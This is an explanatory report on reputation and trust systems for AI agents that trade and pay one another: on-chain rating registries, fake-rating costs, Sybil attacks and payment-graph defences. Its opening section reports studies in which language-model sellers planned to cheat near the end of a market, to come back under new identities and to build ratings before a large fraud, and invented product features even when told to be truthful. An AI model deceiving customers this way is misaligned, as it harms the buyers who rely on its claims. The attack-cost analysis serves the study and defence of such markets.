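### Do language models respond to the incentive?

A language-model agent might cheat less than the theory predicts, because its developer trained it to be honest, or more, because it doesn't connect its lost sales with its lies. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o played both the sellers and the buyers. A seller that described its products honestly made $4 on a good one and $1 on a poor one, while a seller that passed off a poor product as good made $6. Buyers discovered the real quality after paying and rated the seller.

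Before each decision, the researchers asked the sellers about their plans. All of them planned to cheat towards the end, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them. About 63% considered coming back under a new identity, and 23% considered collecting good ratings on cheap sales before cheating on an expensive one. The sellers didn't necessarily carry out these plans. Lei and colleagues cite research showing similar behavior among people on eBay, where sellers' negative feedback rose by 44% before they left the site.

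In a second version, sellers could stake $8 on a claim about quality, and a buyer could challenge the claim for $1. A seller caught lying lost the stake, which turned the $6 profit into a $2 loss. Fraudulent sales fell from an average of 46 per run to 14, sellers' total profit rose by about a third, and buyers' total benefit almost doubled. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers told the sellers about a price war. Frauds then averaged 8 with stakes and 10 without.

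The experiment had only five runs per version and used one model, which is now old. The researchers also set prices so that lying was profitable without a stake and unprofitable with one, so it is unsurprising that the stake made a difference. More importantly, the experiment assumed that every challenge reached the correct verdict, which would be much harder to ensure for a translated manual.

Telling an agent to be honest has little effect. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write product listings in competition with other sellers. Even when told to be truthful, the models invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings. Yang and colleagues then tied the sellers' star ratings, and therefore their sales, to customer complaints.

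The models invented much less when lying lost them sales, but only if the software added a short note after each drop in the rating. The note asked the model to reconsider what might have caused the drop. Stating the rating rule in the prompt didn't produce the same self-correction. The seller's operator would have to add such a note, and a dishonest operator has no reason to.

Yang and colleagues also show how ratings can hurt honest sellers when some satisfied customers complain by mistake. Suppose a seller regains a tenth of its missing reputation each round and loses an amount equal to its complaint rate. If 2% of customers complain by mistake, an honest seller ends up with four stars out of five. The remedy is to penalise sellers only for complaints above the normal rate of mistakes. Yang and colleagues punish well-rated sellers more severely because they assume, without measuring it,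 that customers check trusted sellers less and so complain less often.

### Selling a good record

The owner of a registry token can also sell a good record, because the ratings go with the token. In the example, an honest newcomer would pay up to $91 for the record because it saves the newcomer ten unpaid weeks. A thief who plans to steal $300 and disappear would pay almost $300, so thieves can outbid honest buyers.

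Selling also gives an owner who wants to retire a reason to stay honest to the end, because a clean record is still worth money to a buyer on the last day. Without a buyer, the owner in the example has nothing to lose by stealing in the last week, like the sellers that Lei and colleagues simulated.

The identity registry records past owners, so the boiler firm could ignore ratings from before the last sale. If every customer did that, records would lose their resale value, and retiring owners would again have nothing to lose by cheating. But a seller can easily avoid the check by handing over the private key, because the blockchain then shows no change of owner. A change of key holder may also be innocent, for example when a company moves its accounts to a new security provider.

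### Ratings that customers don't leave

Even if every rating is true, the record can mislead when unhappy customers stay silent. Suppose the translation agent has 100 customers. Ninety would rate it 90, and the ten it cheated would rate it zero. The average is 81 if everyone leaves a rating, but 88 if eight of the cheated customers don't.

A cheated customer has reasons to stay silent. Rating the seller won't bring the money back, and it costs 45 cents on Ethereum at the example prices. The rating also shows the customer's address. If the boiler firm's agent is in the registry because it sells services too, the translation company can retaliate with a zero for another 45 cents, and the contract cannot distinguish that from an honest complaint. Gatta and colleagues cite earlier research on online marketplaces, which found that feedback depends partly on this kind of reciprocity.

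Language models may add to the problem, since the agents that Ren and colleagues studied preferred passing on good news about others to bad news. An operator could correct for this by having ordinary code submit a rating after every job, whatever the result. The seller could then also no longer use customers' silence to tell which of them to threaten.

### What the remedies cost

A stake works best when someone can prove the misconduct. It also costs honest agents money every week. If the operator could earn 10% a year on the $200 elsewhere, the stake costs 38 cents a week, or 4% of the agent's profit. If the operator has to borrow the money at 2% a week, it costs $4, or 40% of the profit. With a borrowed stake, the agent loses only $6 in an unpaid week, so its loss from cheating falls from $291 to $255.

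An honest agent can also lose its stake to a wrong verdict. If the chance of that is 1% per week, it costs the agent an average of $2 a week, a fifth of its profit. An operator without $200 to spare can't take part, which is the drawback Friedman and Resnick saw in entry fees. De Rossi and colleagues' registries don't hold stakes, so someone else has to hold the money and judge the cases.

In escrow, a neutral party holds the payment until the work is done. ERC-8183, an Ethereum standard proposed in February 2026, uses a contract to hold the payment. The customer pays the contract, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether to pay the agent or refund the customer. The translation agent can no longer take the $20 and deliver nothing, as it could with a simple x402 payment.

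But escrow covers only the fee. An agent that delivers a good translation gets its $20 and can still sell the manual to a competitor. The evaluator also needs to be trustworthy. If the boiler firm is the evaluator, it can reject a good translation and use it anyway, and an outside evaluator might take a bribe. Escrow also makes an honest agent wait longer for its money. At 2% a week, a week's delay on $20 costs the agent 40 cents.

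A customer can also limit how much it entrusts to an agent. If the translation agent loses $91 by cheating, a customer could refuse to entrust it with anything the agent could sell for more than $90. This requires no deposit or judge, and it works against agents that build a record on small jobs if the customer raises the limit slowly.

However, the agent can cheat several customers at once. If five customers each entrust it with $20, it can take $100, even though each stayed far below the limit. A proper cap would cover all of the agent's open jobs together, but the registry doesn't record open jobs. A contract that holds stakes or payments could record the ones that go through it. Caps also slow down honest newcomers, who have to complete many small jobs before anyone gives them a large one.

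None of these methods suits a payment of one cent. Each transaction on Ethereum costs at least as much as a plain transfer, about six cents at the example prices, so an escrow with separate steps for paying, submitting and deciding costs at least 19 cents. Cheaper chains reduce the fee, but checking the answer can still easily cost more than the answer did. It also isn't worth filing a claim against a stake over one cent, or paying 45 cents to leave a rating.

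An individual customer hardly needs protection at that price, because it can stop after losing a cent on the first bad answer. *CoopEval*'s results also suggest that agents cooperate better in repeated dealings of this kind. But a seller that sends worthless answers to 10,000 customers makes $100, which is more than the $91 it loses.

Customers who often use the same seller can group their payments. An escrow of $10 for 1,000 requests costs about 2% in fees, and the customer can check a small random sample of the answers. For a single one-cent request to an unknown agent, accepting the risk is cheapest.

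## What did the first on-chain ratings of AI agents show?

There is little sign that real customers wrote the ratings during the first months of the registries that De Rossi and colleagues designed. Ratings can deter cheating only if real customers write them.

Xiong and colleagues collected the registrations and ratings made from the launch of the registries to 13 May 2026 on three blockchains: Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (a separate network linked to the exchange Binance) and Base (a cheaper chain that the exchange Coinbase built on top of Ethereum). They also fetched the files linked from these records and looked up payments in the form that x402 uses.

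| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Entries with no link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Addresses that left ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |

### Entries without agents

Most of the 173,473 registrations don't lead to anything a customer could use. On Ethereum, more than half have no link to a registration file. On BNB Smart Chain, most have a valid file, but it rarely gives an address for reaching the agent. The 49,187 agents that share the most common description there, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", are almost all on that chain.

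The 3%, 4% and 15% are probably too high, because Xiong and colleagues counted the services that files declared without testing whether those services responded. Their validity test was strict, and a file failed if a single identifying line differed from the standard's wording. Including the services in non-compliant files, however, only raises the share on Base to 15.9%.

Some companies register identities in bulk and hand them out later, so an empty entry isn't necessarily a sign of fraud. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. But empty entries are rarely filled in long after registration. Of the Ethereum agents that added a link after registering, 92% did so within a day.

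### Ratings on different scales

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a score that a buyer could rely on:

1. The ratings behind it measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. A few dishonest raters can't move it wherever they like.
3. Each rating comes from a real interaction.
4. Manipulating it costs more than the manipulation brings in.

The ratings fail all four. The scales differ because the standard lets raters choose their own tags and units. On Ethereum, 19 ratings have the tag `review`. Half of them are 4 or lower and the highest is 100, so some customers apparently rated out of 5 and others out of 100. If one customer gives the translation agent 4 out of 5 and another gives it 80 out of 100, the ratings are equivalent, but their average is 42.

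On Base, 764 ratings are above 100, nearly all of them sums of money tagged `revenues`. Another 2,946 ratings on Base are tagged `trade`, and all of them are zero. These zeros look like answers to a yes-or-no question, but an overall average counts them as the worst possible score. Filtering by tag separates revenue from quality, but it doesn't help with a tag like `review`, which contains different kinds of ratings.

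Xiong and colleagues also found 159 agents that said they were registered on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and had ratings on both. If the scores measured quality, an agent that did well on one chain should also do well on the other. There was almost no correlation between the two scores (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), so a buyer couldn't have predicted one from the other. The comparison is a little unfair, because nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which left little variation to correlate.

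### What a better average costs

Suppose the translation agent has ten ratings that average 80, and its operator would like 90. The ten ratings add up to 800. If the operator adds k ratings of 100 from other addresses, the average becomes

(800 + 100k) / (10 + k)

which is 90 when k is 10. Xiong and colleagues measured what raters actually paid in fees. The median was $0.055 per rating on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Ten ratings therefore cost 55 cents on Ethereum and about three cents on Base.

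In general, an agent with n ratings that average m needs

k = n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

perfect ratings to reach the target t, rounded up. The number grows with the length of the record. With 100 honest ratings averaging 80, the operator needs 100 fake ones, which cost 27 cents on Base. It also grows as the target approaches 100. Going from 80 to 95 with ten honest ratings takes 30 fakes, or eight cents.

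Lowering a score costs even less. If the translation agent has ten ratings that average 90, a rival can bring the average down to 75 with two ratings of zero, for about half a cent.

All this assumes that ratings stay between 0 and 100. The contract doesn't enforce that. It accepts values up to a 1 followed by 38 zeros, so one rating is enough. The value it needs is

v = (n + 1) × t − n × m

In the example, that is 11 × 90 − 800 = 190. The agent with the most ratings in the data had 1,552, averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

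Most agents are far easier targets than that one because they have only a few ratings each. Xiong and colleagues looked at ratings that seemed to use a 0–100 scale and calculated how many perfect ratings each agent would need to reach 90. The median agent on every chain needed one, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

These attacks don't work on a buyer who counts only raters it trusts, but hardly any agent has ratings from firms a buyer would know.

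The fourth condition depends on how much money the score controls. Among agents on Base that could be clearly matched to payments, the median agent had received $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. Xiong and colleagues point out that the median is 259 times the cost of a rating, so cheating costs little compared with what it could bring in. But there was also little to steal. The boiler firm's $20 job is worth more than the average paid agent on Base had visibly earned. The researchers did not try to show that anyone had lost money because of a manipulated score.

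### Few signs of customers

Almost no ratings include the optional proof of payment or a reference to the task. Both are missing from 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base, and 100% on BNB Smart Chain.

Raters might have paid without attaching the proof, so Xiong and colleagues also searched Base for payments. Only 6.2% of the raters had ever sent anyone USDC in the way x402 does. The other 93.8% wrote 94.9% of the ratings. Some of them may be real customers who used a free service, paid by card, or paid from a different address than the one they rated from, but it would be surprising if most of them were.

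The registration files give a simpler reason to doubt the ratings. Of the 28,592 agents with ratings on Base, 11,800 had no link to a registration file when the data ended, so customers could hardly have found them through the registry.

### Who paid the first fee

Xiong and colleagues checked whether raters were independent by tracing where their money came from. A new address needs some of the chain's currency to pay for gas, and normally somebody has to send it. The researchers grouped raters by the address that first funded them. If address A first funded raters B and C, then B and C belong to the same group. Longer chains also count, so if A funded B and B funded C, both belong to A's group. The researchers joined groups across the three blockchains when they shared an address. They left out smart contracts as funders, because many unrelated people receive money through the same contract.

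They flagged every rater that shared a funder with another, removed those raters' ratings and recalculated the scores.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings they wrote | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left without any rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change where some ratings remained | −11.0 points | +9.1 points | +0.2 points |

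On BNB Smart Chain and Base, removing the flagged ratings mostly doesn't correct the scores. It leaves nothing to calculate a score from.

On Ethereum, flagged ratings most affected the agents that a buyer would be most likely to consider. Among rated agents with a valid file and a service, 81% had flagged ratings. When these were removed, the median score fell by 15.9 points among agents that still had other ratings.

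### Strangers with the same funder

A shared funder doesn't prove that two raters are the same person. If the boiler firm and a toolmaker each buy ether on the same exchange and withdraw it to a new address, the exchange's wallet is the first funder of both, and the method would group them although they are unrelated. Leaving out contracts doesn't solve this, because exchanges usually pay out from ordinary accounts. Xiong and colleagues don't report removing exchange wallets. Platforms that give new users a little money for fees would cause the same problem.

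In a made-up example, 300 of 1,000 raters are fakes funded by a few operators, and 500 of the 700 honest raters withdrew their first ether from a handful of exchange wallets. The method would flag 800 raters, or 80%, which is close to the figures in the table, but 500 of those raters are honest.

Some of the study's data fits this worry. On Ethereum, the flagged raters averaged fewer than three ratings each, and the others averaged about eleven. Throwaway addresses would have low counts, but so would ordinary customers who bought ether on an exchange and left a rating or two.

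On Base, 770 ratings declare a payment proof, and the method flags 92.6% of them, the same share as among ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that declared proofs mean little, since a rater can write anything in that field. But 669 of these ratings contain an x402 payment number that leads to an actual transfer on the blockchain. All but one of the transfers went into the same escrow contract, run by the Agent Commerce Protocol. Either operators were paying for jobs to fake customers, or the method was flagging real customers of one platform. It is unclear which, because the data don't show which agent a payment into the shared escrow was for.

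The evidence from the raters' behaviour is much stronger. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 addresses with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings for just 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings on the chain. They wrote 6,295 of them within 24 hours. A shared exchange does not explain that pattern. The ratings may not have been meant to flatter the agents, though, since 73% were exactly 70 and someone buying praise would presumably have asked for higher scores. They look more like the output of a script. The many scores of 70 also explain why scores on that chain rose once the flagged ratings were removed.

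On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses through a contract. Each address gave ten agents a perfect score of 100, and 79 of the 80 were not used afterwards. This is the clearest case of fake praise in the study. The first-funder rule alone would have missed it because the money came from a contract. The researchers found it by tracing the funding through the contract to the person behind it.

The method therefore produces both false positives and false negatives. It seems safe to say that a few coordinated parties wrote most of the ratings on BNB Smart Chain and Base. The figures of 73.5%, 59.2% and 90.6% are shares of raters with a common funder, not shares of fake raters.

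### The first 10,000 agents on Ethereum

A dataset that Liu collected independently broadly supports these findings. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) records the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, all registered within eight hours on 29 January, and their state on 9 April. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) analyses the same data, so the two papers count as one source. These agents are also among the 32,343 on Ethereum that Xiong and colleagues studied.

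Mafrur and Khusumanegara found that only 67 of the 10,000 agents listed a service and 628 had a rating. Ten owners held 51% of the agents. A single address wrote 645 of the 980 ratings. Only 18 agents had ratings from more than one address, so the average for nearly every rated agent reflected one address's opinion.

Liu takes the busiest rater and a few similar addresses to be automated monitors. The busiest rated 576 different agents, almost always under tags for trustworthiness and for whether the agent was responding. A monitor that checks each day whether the translation agent's server is up has a real reason to leave ratings. But it has never bought a translation, so it can't attach a payment, and its ratings would count among the 98.7% without evidence. Such ratings are honest and possibly useful, but they would mislead a buyer who reads them as customer reviews.

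A third count, in OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, covers Ethereum until 9 June. About 95% of some 34,000 agents had no raters, almost exactly the figure from Xiong and colleagues. One reader replied that agents may deal with each other a great deal off-chain and record only some of those dealings in the registry. This is possible, so the missing ratings don't show that agents have no dealings with each other, but the boiler firm can only consult what is on record.

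### Growth since May

Registrations have since grown, though there is no agreed total. In March, The Defiant's *BNB Smart Chain Becomes Home to Most ERC-8004 AI Agents* (2026) cited a tracker that counted nearly 130,000 across all chains. *Where anyone was rated*, a page from ASPERN, a firm that monitors automated finance, reported 2,361,344 in early December, up from the firm's October count of 941,317.

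Registrations are unlikely to have more than doubled in about six weeks. Part of the jump may come from a new way of counting, because the site changed its label between the two dates from registrations it had "read" to a "live count". *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* (Lehmann, 2026) gives an undated total of 1,172,447 registrations for a list of chains that doesn't include BNB Smart Chain. Of those registrations, 87,754 (about 7%) had a working file.

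For a buyer, the number of registered agents matters less than whether they work and have more than one rater, and that hasn't improved much. On 2 December, ASPERN contacted 2,520 servers that agents had listed, and 369 responded normally. It found that 217,906 of the 236,855 rated agents (92%) had a single rater, up from 81% in October. Ten addresses had written 34% of the 912,753 ratings, down from 42%. So more addresses are leaving ratings, but they rarely rate the same agent.

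### Did the standard promise more?

The registry's defenders say that these findings test something that was never promised. In *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from Alchemy, which sells access to blockchains, Singh (2026) acknowledges that fake ratings are cheap and advises against using unfiltered averages. He argues that the standard is only meant to put signals about agents in one public format, instead of scattering them across private databases, and leaves the scoring to others. Xiong and colleagues agree that the standard doesn't present the plain average as a measure of trust, but object that the services meant to judge the raters don't exist yet and would have to work with the same ratings.

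Singh sensibly recommends counting only ratings that come with a payment receipt, but in May that would have left 772 of the more than 155,000 ratings on the three chains combined. Excluding the flagged raters as well would have left 57. The defence is fair to the standard's designers, who were open about what they left to others, but it doesn't give the boiler firm a score it can use.

### Six proposed repairs

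Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for the next version:

1. Define one test for whether an agent is live, and hide entries that fail it from searches.
2. Give each tag a fixed unit, range and direction, have the contract reject values outside the range, and add one official tag for an overall rating.
3. Replace the plain average with a median or an average that drops extreme values, limit how much each rater counts, and give more weight to agents with many raters who can show evidence.
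4. Require each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can check. Failing that, report ratings with and without evidence separately.
5. Make influence more expensive as more money depends on the score, for example with a deposit that a rater loses after a successful dispute.
6. Group raters by funder or confirmed identity, limit the influence of each group, and extend the ban on rating one's own agent to the owner's whole group.

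The first two are easy to justify, and some developers already do part of this. For example, the Nuwa project's modified version of the contracts keeps all values between 0 and 100.

The third, using the median, stops a single extreme rating from skewing the score but hardly changes the price of an ordinary attack. If an agent has ten honest ratings of 80 and ten fake ones of 100, the two middle values are 80 and 100, so the median is 90, and the operator has paid the same three cents as before. Limiting each rater to one rating would force the operator to use ten addresses instead of one, which adds the fees for ten small transfers, each using about a seventh as much gas as a rating.

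The fourth and fifth would make a real difference because they would raise the price of fake ratings. An operator could still pay its own agent for a fake job, but if an escrow service keeps a share of each payment, the larger the job, the more this costs. Systems that derive ratings from the pattern of payments go further in making fake ratings expensive.

The sixth would build the first-funder method's weakness into the standard. Counting exchange wallets as funders would make thousands of unrelated customers share one small allowance of influence, but excluding them would let an attacker avoid the grouping by withdrawing money for each fake rater from an exchange. Confirmed identities don't have this problem, but someone has to confirm them, and raters would lose some privacy.

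Xiong and colleagues haven't built or tested any of these changes. They sent their main findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised their paper in October after the team commented. According to Singh, the standard was still a draft in September, after one redesign, and its developers were reworking the validation registry. A new version could require evidence for future ratings, but the old ratings would remain on the blockchain, so buyers and scoring services would still need a rule for ignoring them.

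## Can a reputation system resist fake identities?

Xiong and colleagues tried to work out after the fact which raters were the same person by tracing who had funded whom. Such tracing would matter less in a system that resisted fake identities, because a fake rater would add nothing to a score or would cost its operator more than it brought in. Researchers have worked on such systems for more than twenty years, at first mainly for file-sharing networks. In autumn 2026, two groups published designs for payments between AI agents.

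### Why strangers can't prove that they are different

John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) proved that fake identities are hard to guard against when computers can identify each other only through messages. The boiler firm, for example, sees an address but not who is behind it. Two strangers can convince the firm that they are separate only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone.

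For example, the firm could send a puzzle to each of the ten addresses that praised the translation agent. Douceur suggests asking for a number that, combined with a random text, gives a hash ending in a certain number of zeros. Finding it takes many guesses and checking it takes one. Suppose an ordinary computer needs a minute to solve the puzzle, and the firm allows a minute. An attacker can still get around the test in four ways:

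1. If its computer is ten times as fast as an ordinary one, it can pass as ten raters.
2. If the firm tests the addresses one after another, even an ordinary computer can pass as any number of raters, because it is free again after each puzzle.
3. If the firm also accepts anyone for whom five accepted raters vouch, an attacker with five accepted identities can vouch for as many more as it likes.
4. If 100 honest firms run their own tests at different times and five vouchers are enough, one ordinary computer can pass as 20 raters by showing a different identity to each group of five firms.

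The test works only if everyone has a similar computer and all the firms test everyone at the same moment, which Douceur considers unrealistic in a large system. The alternative is an authority that makes sure each party has only one identity.

Some systems depend implicitly on an authority. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organizations that assign those addresses. A proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would have unintentionally removed much of the network's protection against fake identities.

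Money is a better test than computing power in one respect, because the same computer can solve one puzzle after another, while money paid to a stranger can't be spent again. Ten payments cost ten times as much as one, whenever they take place. This works only if the attacker isn't paying another address of their own.

### Scores that are the same for everyone

Another approach is to accept that there will be fake identities and calculate scores so that the fakes don't help anyone. In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that a large class of scores can't achieve this. The computer scientist Traupman summarises their result: any symmetric reputation system is open to Sybil attacks, at least in theory. In a symmetric system, scores depend only on the pattern of who rated whom, so they would stay the same if all the participants got new names. An average of all ratings and a count of an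 agent's customers are both symmetric.

The proof works by copying the whole market. Suppose the best translator has the highest score and the attacker has a poor one. The attacker creates a fake twin of every participant and has the twins rate one another exactly as the originals did. The market now consists of two identical halves, so a symmetric score gives the best translator's twin, which the attacker controls, the same score as the best translator. A symmetric score can avoid this only by rating everybody the same, which makes it useless.

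Copying a real market would be affordable. At the median fee on Base, copying all of that chain's ratings from mid-May would cost about $330, plus the fees for registering the duplicate identities.

Cheng and Friedman also showed that certain asymmetric scores are Sybil-proof, according to *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021). An asymmetric score gives some participants a special role, either a fixed group that everybody trusts or whoever is asking for the score. The registry's `getSummary` function is asymmetric because the caller has to name the raters to count. That protects a buyer who already knows enough raters. The systems below try to protect the buyer even when it doesn't know the seller's customers.

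### EigenTrust and its trusted starting nodes

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes a way to reduce downloads of fake files in networks where strangers share files. The algorithm gives each participant a single trust value based on the files it has uploaded, and relies on a fixed group of participants who are trusted from the start.

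The calculation works as if participants were passing points around. In each round, they give their points to those whose files they liked, in proportion to how satisfied they were, so praise from a participant with many points counts for more. The rounds continue until each participant's share of the points stops changing.

This alone wouldn't stop a ring of fakes that praise only each other, because the ring would never pass points to outsiders. EigenTrust therefore starts from a few participants whom everyone trusts, such as the network's founders, and moves a fixed share of all points to them in every round.

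Suppose there are 100 points, the fixed share is 15%, and the ring starts with 50 points. If no outsider praises the ring, it has 42.5 points after one round and fewer than 10 after ten rounds, and its share keeps shrinking towards zero. But if an honest participant is fooled and hands the ring one point per round, the ring's total settles at the value where

x = 0.85 × (x + 1)

which is about 5.7 points. The number of fakes doesn't appear in the formula, so creating more of them doesn't help. The ring has still turned one point of misplaced trust into almost six.

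An attacker can exploit this by using one group of identities to earn points through honest work and pass them to a second group that cheats. According to Donato, Paniccia and colleagues, EigenTrust is very effective against three other attacks but does poorly against one organised by two kinds of malicious participants.

Somebody also has to choose the trusted participants, and everyone's scores depend on that choice. In a market for AI agents, the likely candidates would be large exchanges, payment companies or trade associations. A careless or corrupt one would affect every buyer's scores.

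### Trust from the buyer's own position

Alternatively, each buyer can start from the businesses it already deals with. Suppose the boiler firm trusts a pump maker with up to $30 and a toolmaker with up to $20. The pump maker trusts an honest translator with $25. The toolmaker trusts the same translator with $10 and, by mistake, a fraudster with $5. The fraudster also runs a translation agent and 50 fake customers, each of which trusts that agent with $1,000.

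If each amount is the width of a pipe, a translator's score is the most that could flow to it from the boiler firm. The honest translator can receive $25 through the pump maker and $10 through the toolmaker, so it scores 35. The fraudster's agent scores only 5 because, although the fake customers have wide pipes to it, everything that reaches them has to come through the $5 pipe from the toolmaker. The score would still be 5 with 10,000 fake customers.

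In graph theory, a cut is a set of pipes whose removal would separate the buyer from the seller. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest possible flow equals the total capacity of the narrowest cut. The attacker can add any number of fake identities on its own side of that cut without changing the score. To raise the score, it has to get real businesses to trust it more.

How hard it is for an attacker to form links depends on what creates them. If a friendly message were enough, an attacker could send thousands. The two systems from 2026 both use payments to create links.

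The buyer also can't rely on one public score. The toolmaker and the boiler firm may see different scores for the same translator, and a buyer with no links gets no score.

### Anduin

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rate sellers using past payments. They work at Circle, which issues USDC and has an interest in agents paying this way. Their data cover 66.1 million x402 payments on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments totaled only $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

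Anduin uses a graph with buyers on one side and sellers on the other. A link means that a buyer has paid a seller, and its weight is the amount. To rate an unfamiliar seller for the boiler firm, Anduin looks for a three-step route from the firm to a seller it already uses, then to another customer of that seller, and then to the unfamiliar seller.

Ramji and colleagues illustrate their three ratings with a small example. The firm has paid $4 to a seller it knows. Customer A has paid $8 to that seller and $8 to a new one. Customer B has paid $1 to each seller.

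- The flow rating is the largest amount that could flow from the firm to the new seller. The firm's own link carries only $4, so the rating is 4.
- The sum rating lets every customer use the firm's $4 separately. Customer A contributes 4 and customer B contributes 1, which gives 5.
- The amplified rating multiplies the firm's link by the number of customers who have paid both sellers. There are two, so the link now carries $8. Customer A alone can use all of it, and the rating is 8.

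The flow rating is the most cautious, but it often can't distinguish between sellers. Every seller who could receive the firm's full $4 gets a rating of 4, and in the tests 78% of buyers saw ties. The other two ratings give extra credit when several customers have chosen the same seller.

To fake such a route, an attacker needs a fake customer that has paid a seller the firm already uses. The attacker loses that money because it goes to an honest business. The fake customer's payment to the attacker's own agent is almost free. Ramji and colleagues prove that if the attacker has spent m dollars at honest sellers, none of the three ratings can exceed m, however many identities the attacker creates. In the example, a rating of 8 would cost the attacker at least $8.

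### A test on 813 buyers

Ramji and colleagues tried to predict what buyers would do next from payments made in the 90 days up to 21 June. They could test only the 813 of 136,646 buyers who, within the next 30 days, paid an established seller they had never paid before. These buyers had about 380 candidate sellers each on average. The researchers checked how often each rule put the buyer's actual choice in first place, then calculated what an attacker would have to spend to reach the top of the list for all 813 buyers.

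| Rule | Real choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular seller | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Similar buyers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The "similar buyers" rule, a standard method in online shops, counts how many customers of the buyer's existing sellers have also paid the candidate. It ignores amounts, so an attacker can raise the count with fake customers that each make two tiny payments, one to an existing seller and one to the candidate. The amplified rating is about as accurate and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The $8,259 is 20% of everything the 813 buyers spent in the 90 days.

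First place costs an attacker the most when sellers are ranked by popularity, because the attacker would have to outdo a seller with millions of payments. But popularity is a poor guide to what a particular buyer wants, and a place in the top ten costs $848.

The advantage also shrinks further down the list. Reaching the top 25 costs an attacker $554 under the amplified rating and $50 under the similarity rule. A buyer is therefore much better protected if their agent picks the first result than if it reads 25 descriptions and can be persuaded by any of them.

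### What Anduin can't do

A buyer with no payment history sees no ratings, because the routes have to start from its own payments. If the boiler firm has never used x402, Anduin can't help it choose a translator. A new seller has no rating until one of the buyer's fellow customers has paid it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a list of vetted sellers, but buyers would then have to rely on whoever does the vetting.

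A payment also doesn't show that the customer was happy. The boiler firm would pay for a bad translation before reading it, and the payment would count in the translator's favour. Repeat business would be better evidence, but 51% of the buyer-seller pairs in the data had only one payment. Counting the number of different days on which a customer paid improved the predictions slightly, with the amplified rating then right 25.5% of the time. It would also force an attacker to wait. Ramji and colleagues left this version out of their main cost comparison because they couldn't put a price on waiting.

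A related weakness is that the test measures whether Anduin predicts buyers' choices, which can be bad. If everyone used the same overpriced translator, a rule that recommended it would score well.

The average cost of an attack hides large differences between buyers. The biggest of the 813 buyers had spent $12,612, and an attacker could reach first place on its list for $291, or 2.3% of that. The 734 smallest had spent $3,765 between them, and adding them to the attack raised its cost by $2,769. Relative to spending, the buyer most worth attacking is therefore much less protected than the small ones. The attacker has to outbid the best honest candidate on a list, and the cost of doing so doesn't necessarily rise with the buyer's budget.

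The proof also assumes that the attacker owns none of the sellers the buyer already pays. An attacker can easily become one of those sellers by offering a cheap service that works. Suppose the boiler firm has bought $4 worth of weather data from a company that the attacker secretly runs. The attacker creates 1,000 fake customers that each pay $4 to the weather company and $4 to the attacker's translation agent. The attacker keeps all the money except about $34 in fees, at the study's average of 1.7 cents per payment. The translation agent's sum and amplified ratings would both rise to 4,000, but its flow rating would stay at 4 because the firm's own $4 still limits it. The sum and amplified ratings give extra credit for having many customers, which makes them more accurate but also makes them unsafe in this case.

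An attacker that pays honest sellers gets something in return, such as data or computing time. It may be able to use or resell this, so its net cost could be below the figures in the table.

### AgentValve

Buyers can use ratings to choose a seller, but not to decide how much to risk. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses the same kind of graph to limit payments. Each link is an amount of trust that one agent extends to another, and a smart contract allows a payment only if there is enough unused trust along the links from the buyer to the seller.

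Suppose the boiler firm trusts the pump maker with $30, and the pump maker trusts the translation agent with $25. The firm wants to pay $20 for the manual:

1. A program outside the blockchain searches for a route. Anyone can run one, and nobody has to trust it, because the contract checks the result.
2. The contract confirms that both links have $20 free, sends the money to the translation agent and reserves $20 on each link. Until the payment is settled, nobody else can use that part of the links.
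3. The firm gives feedback. If it is satisfied, the contract releases the reservation and adds a direct link of $20 from the firm to the translation agent. If it is neutral or doesn't answer in time, the contract only releases the reservation. If it is dissatisfied, the $20 disappears from both links for good.

The firm doesn't get its $20 back after a bad translation. What it gains is that the same links can't support the next fraud.

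The reservation stops attackers from using the same trust many times at once. In an example from the paper, two honest agents each trust a malicious one with $10, and the malicious agent controls four fakes with links of $1,000 among themselves. The honest agents can have at most $20 in total at risk with the whole group at any time. Without reservations, each of the four fakes could collect $20 at the same time.

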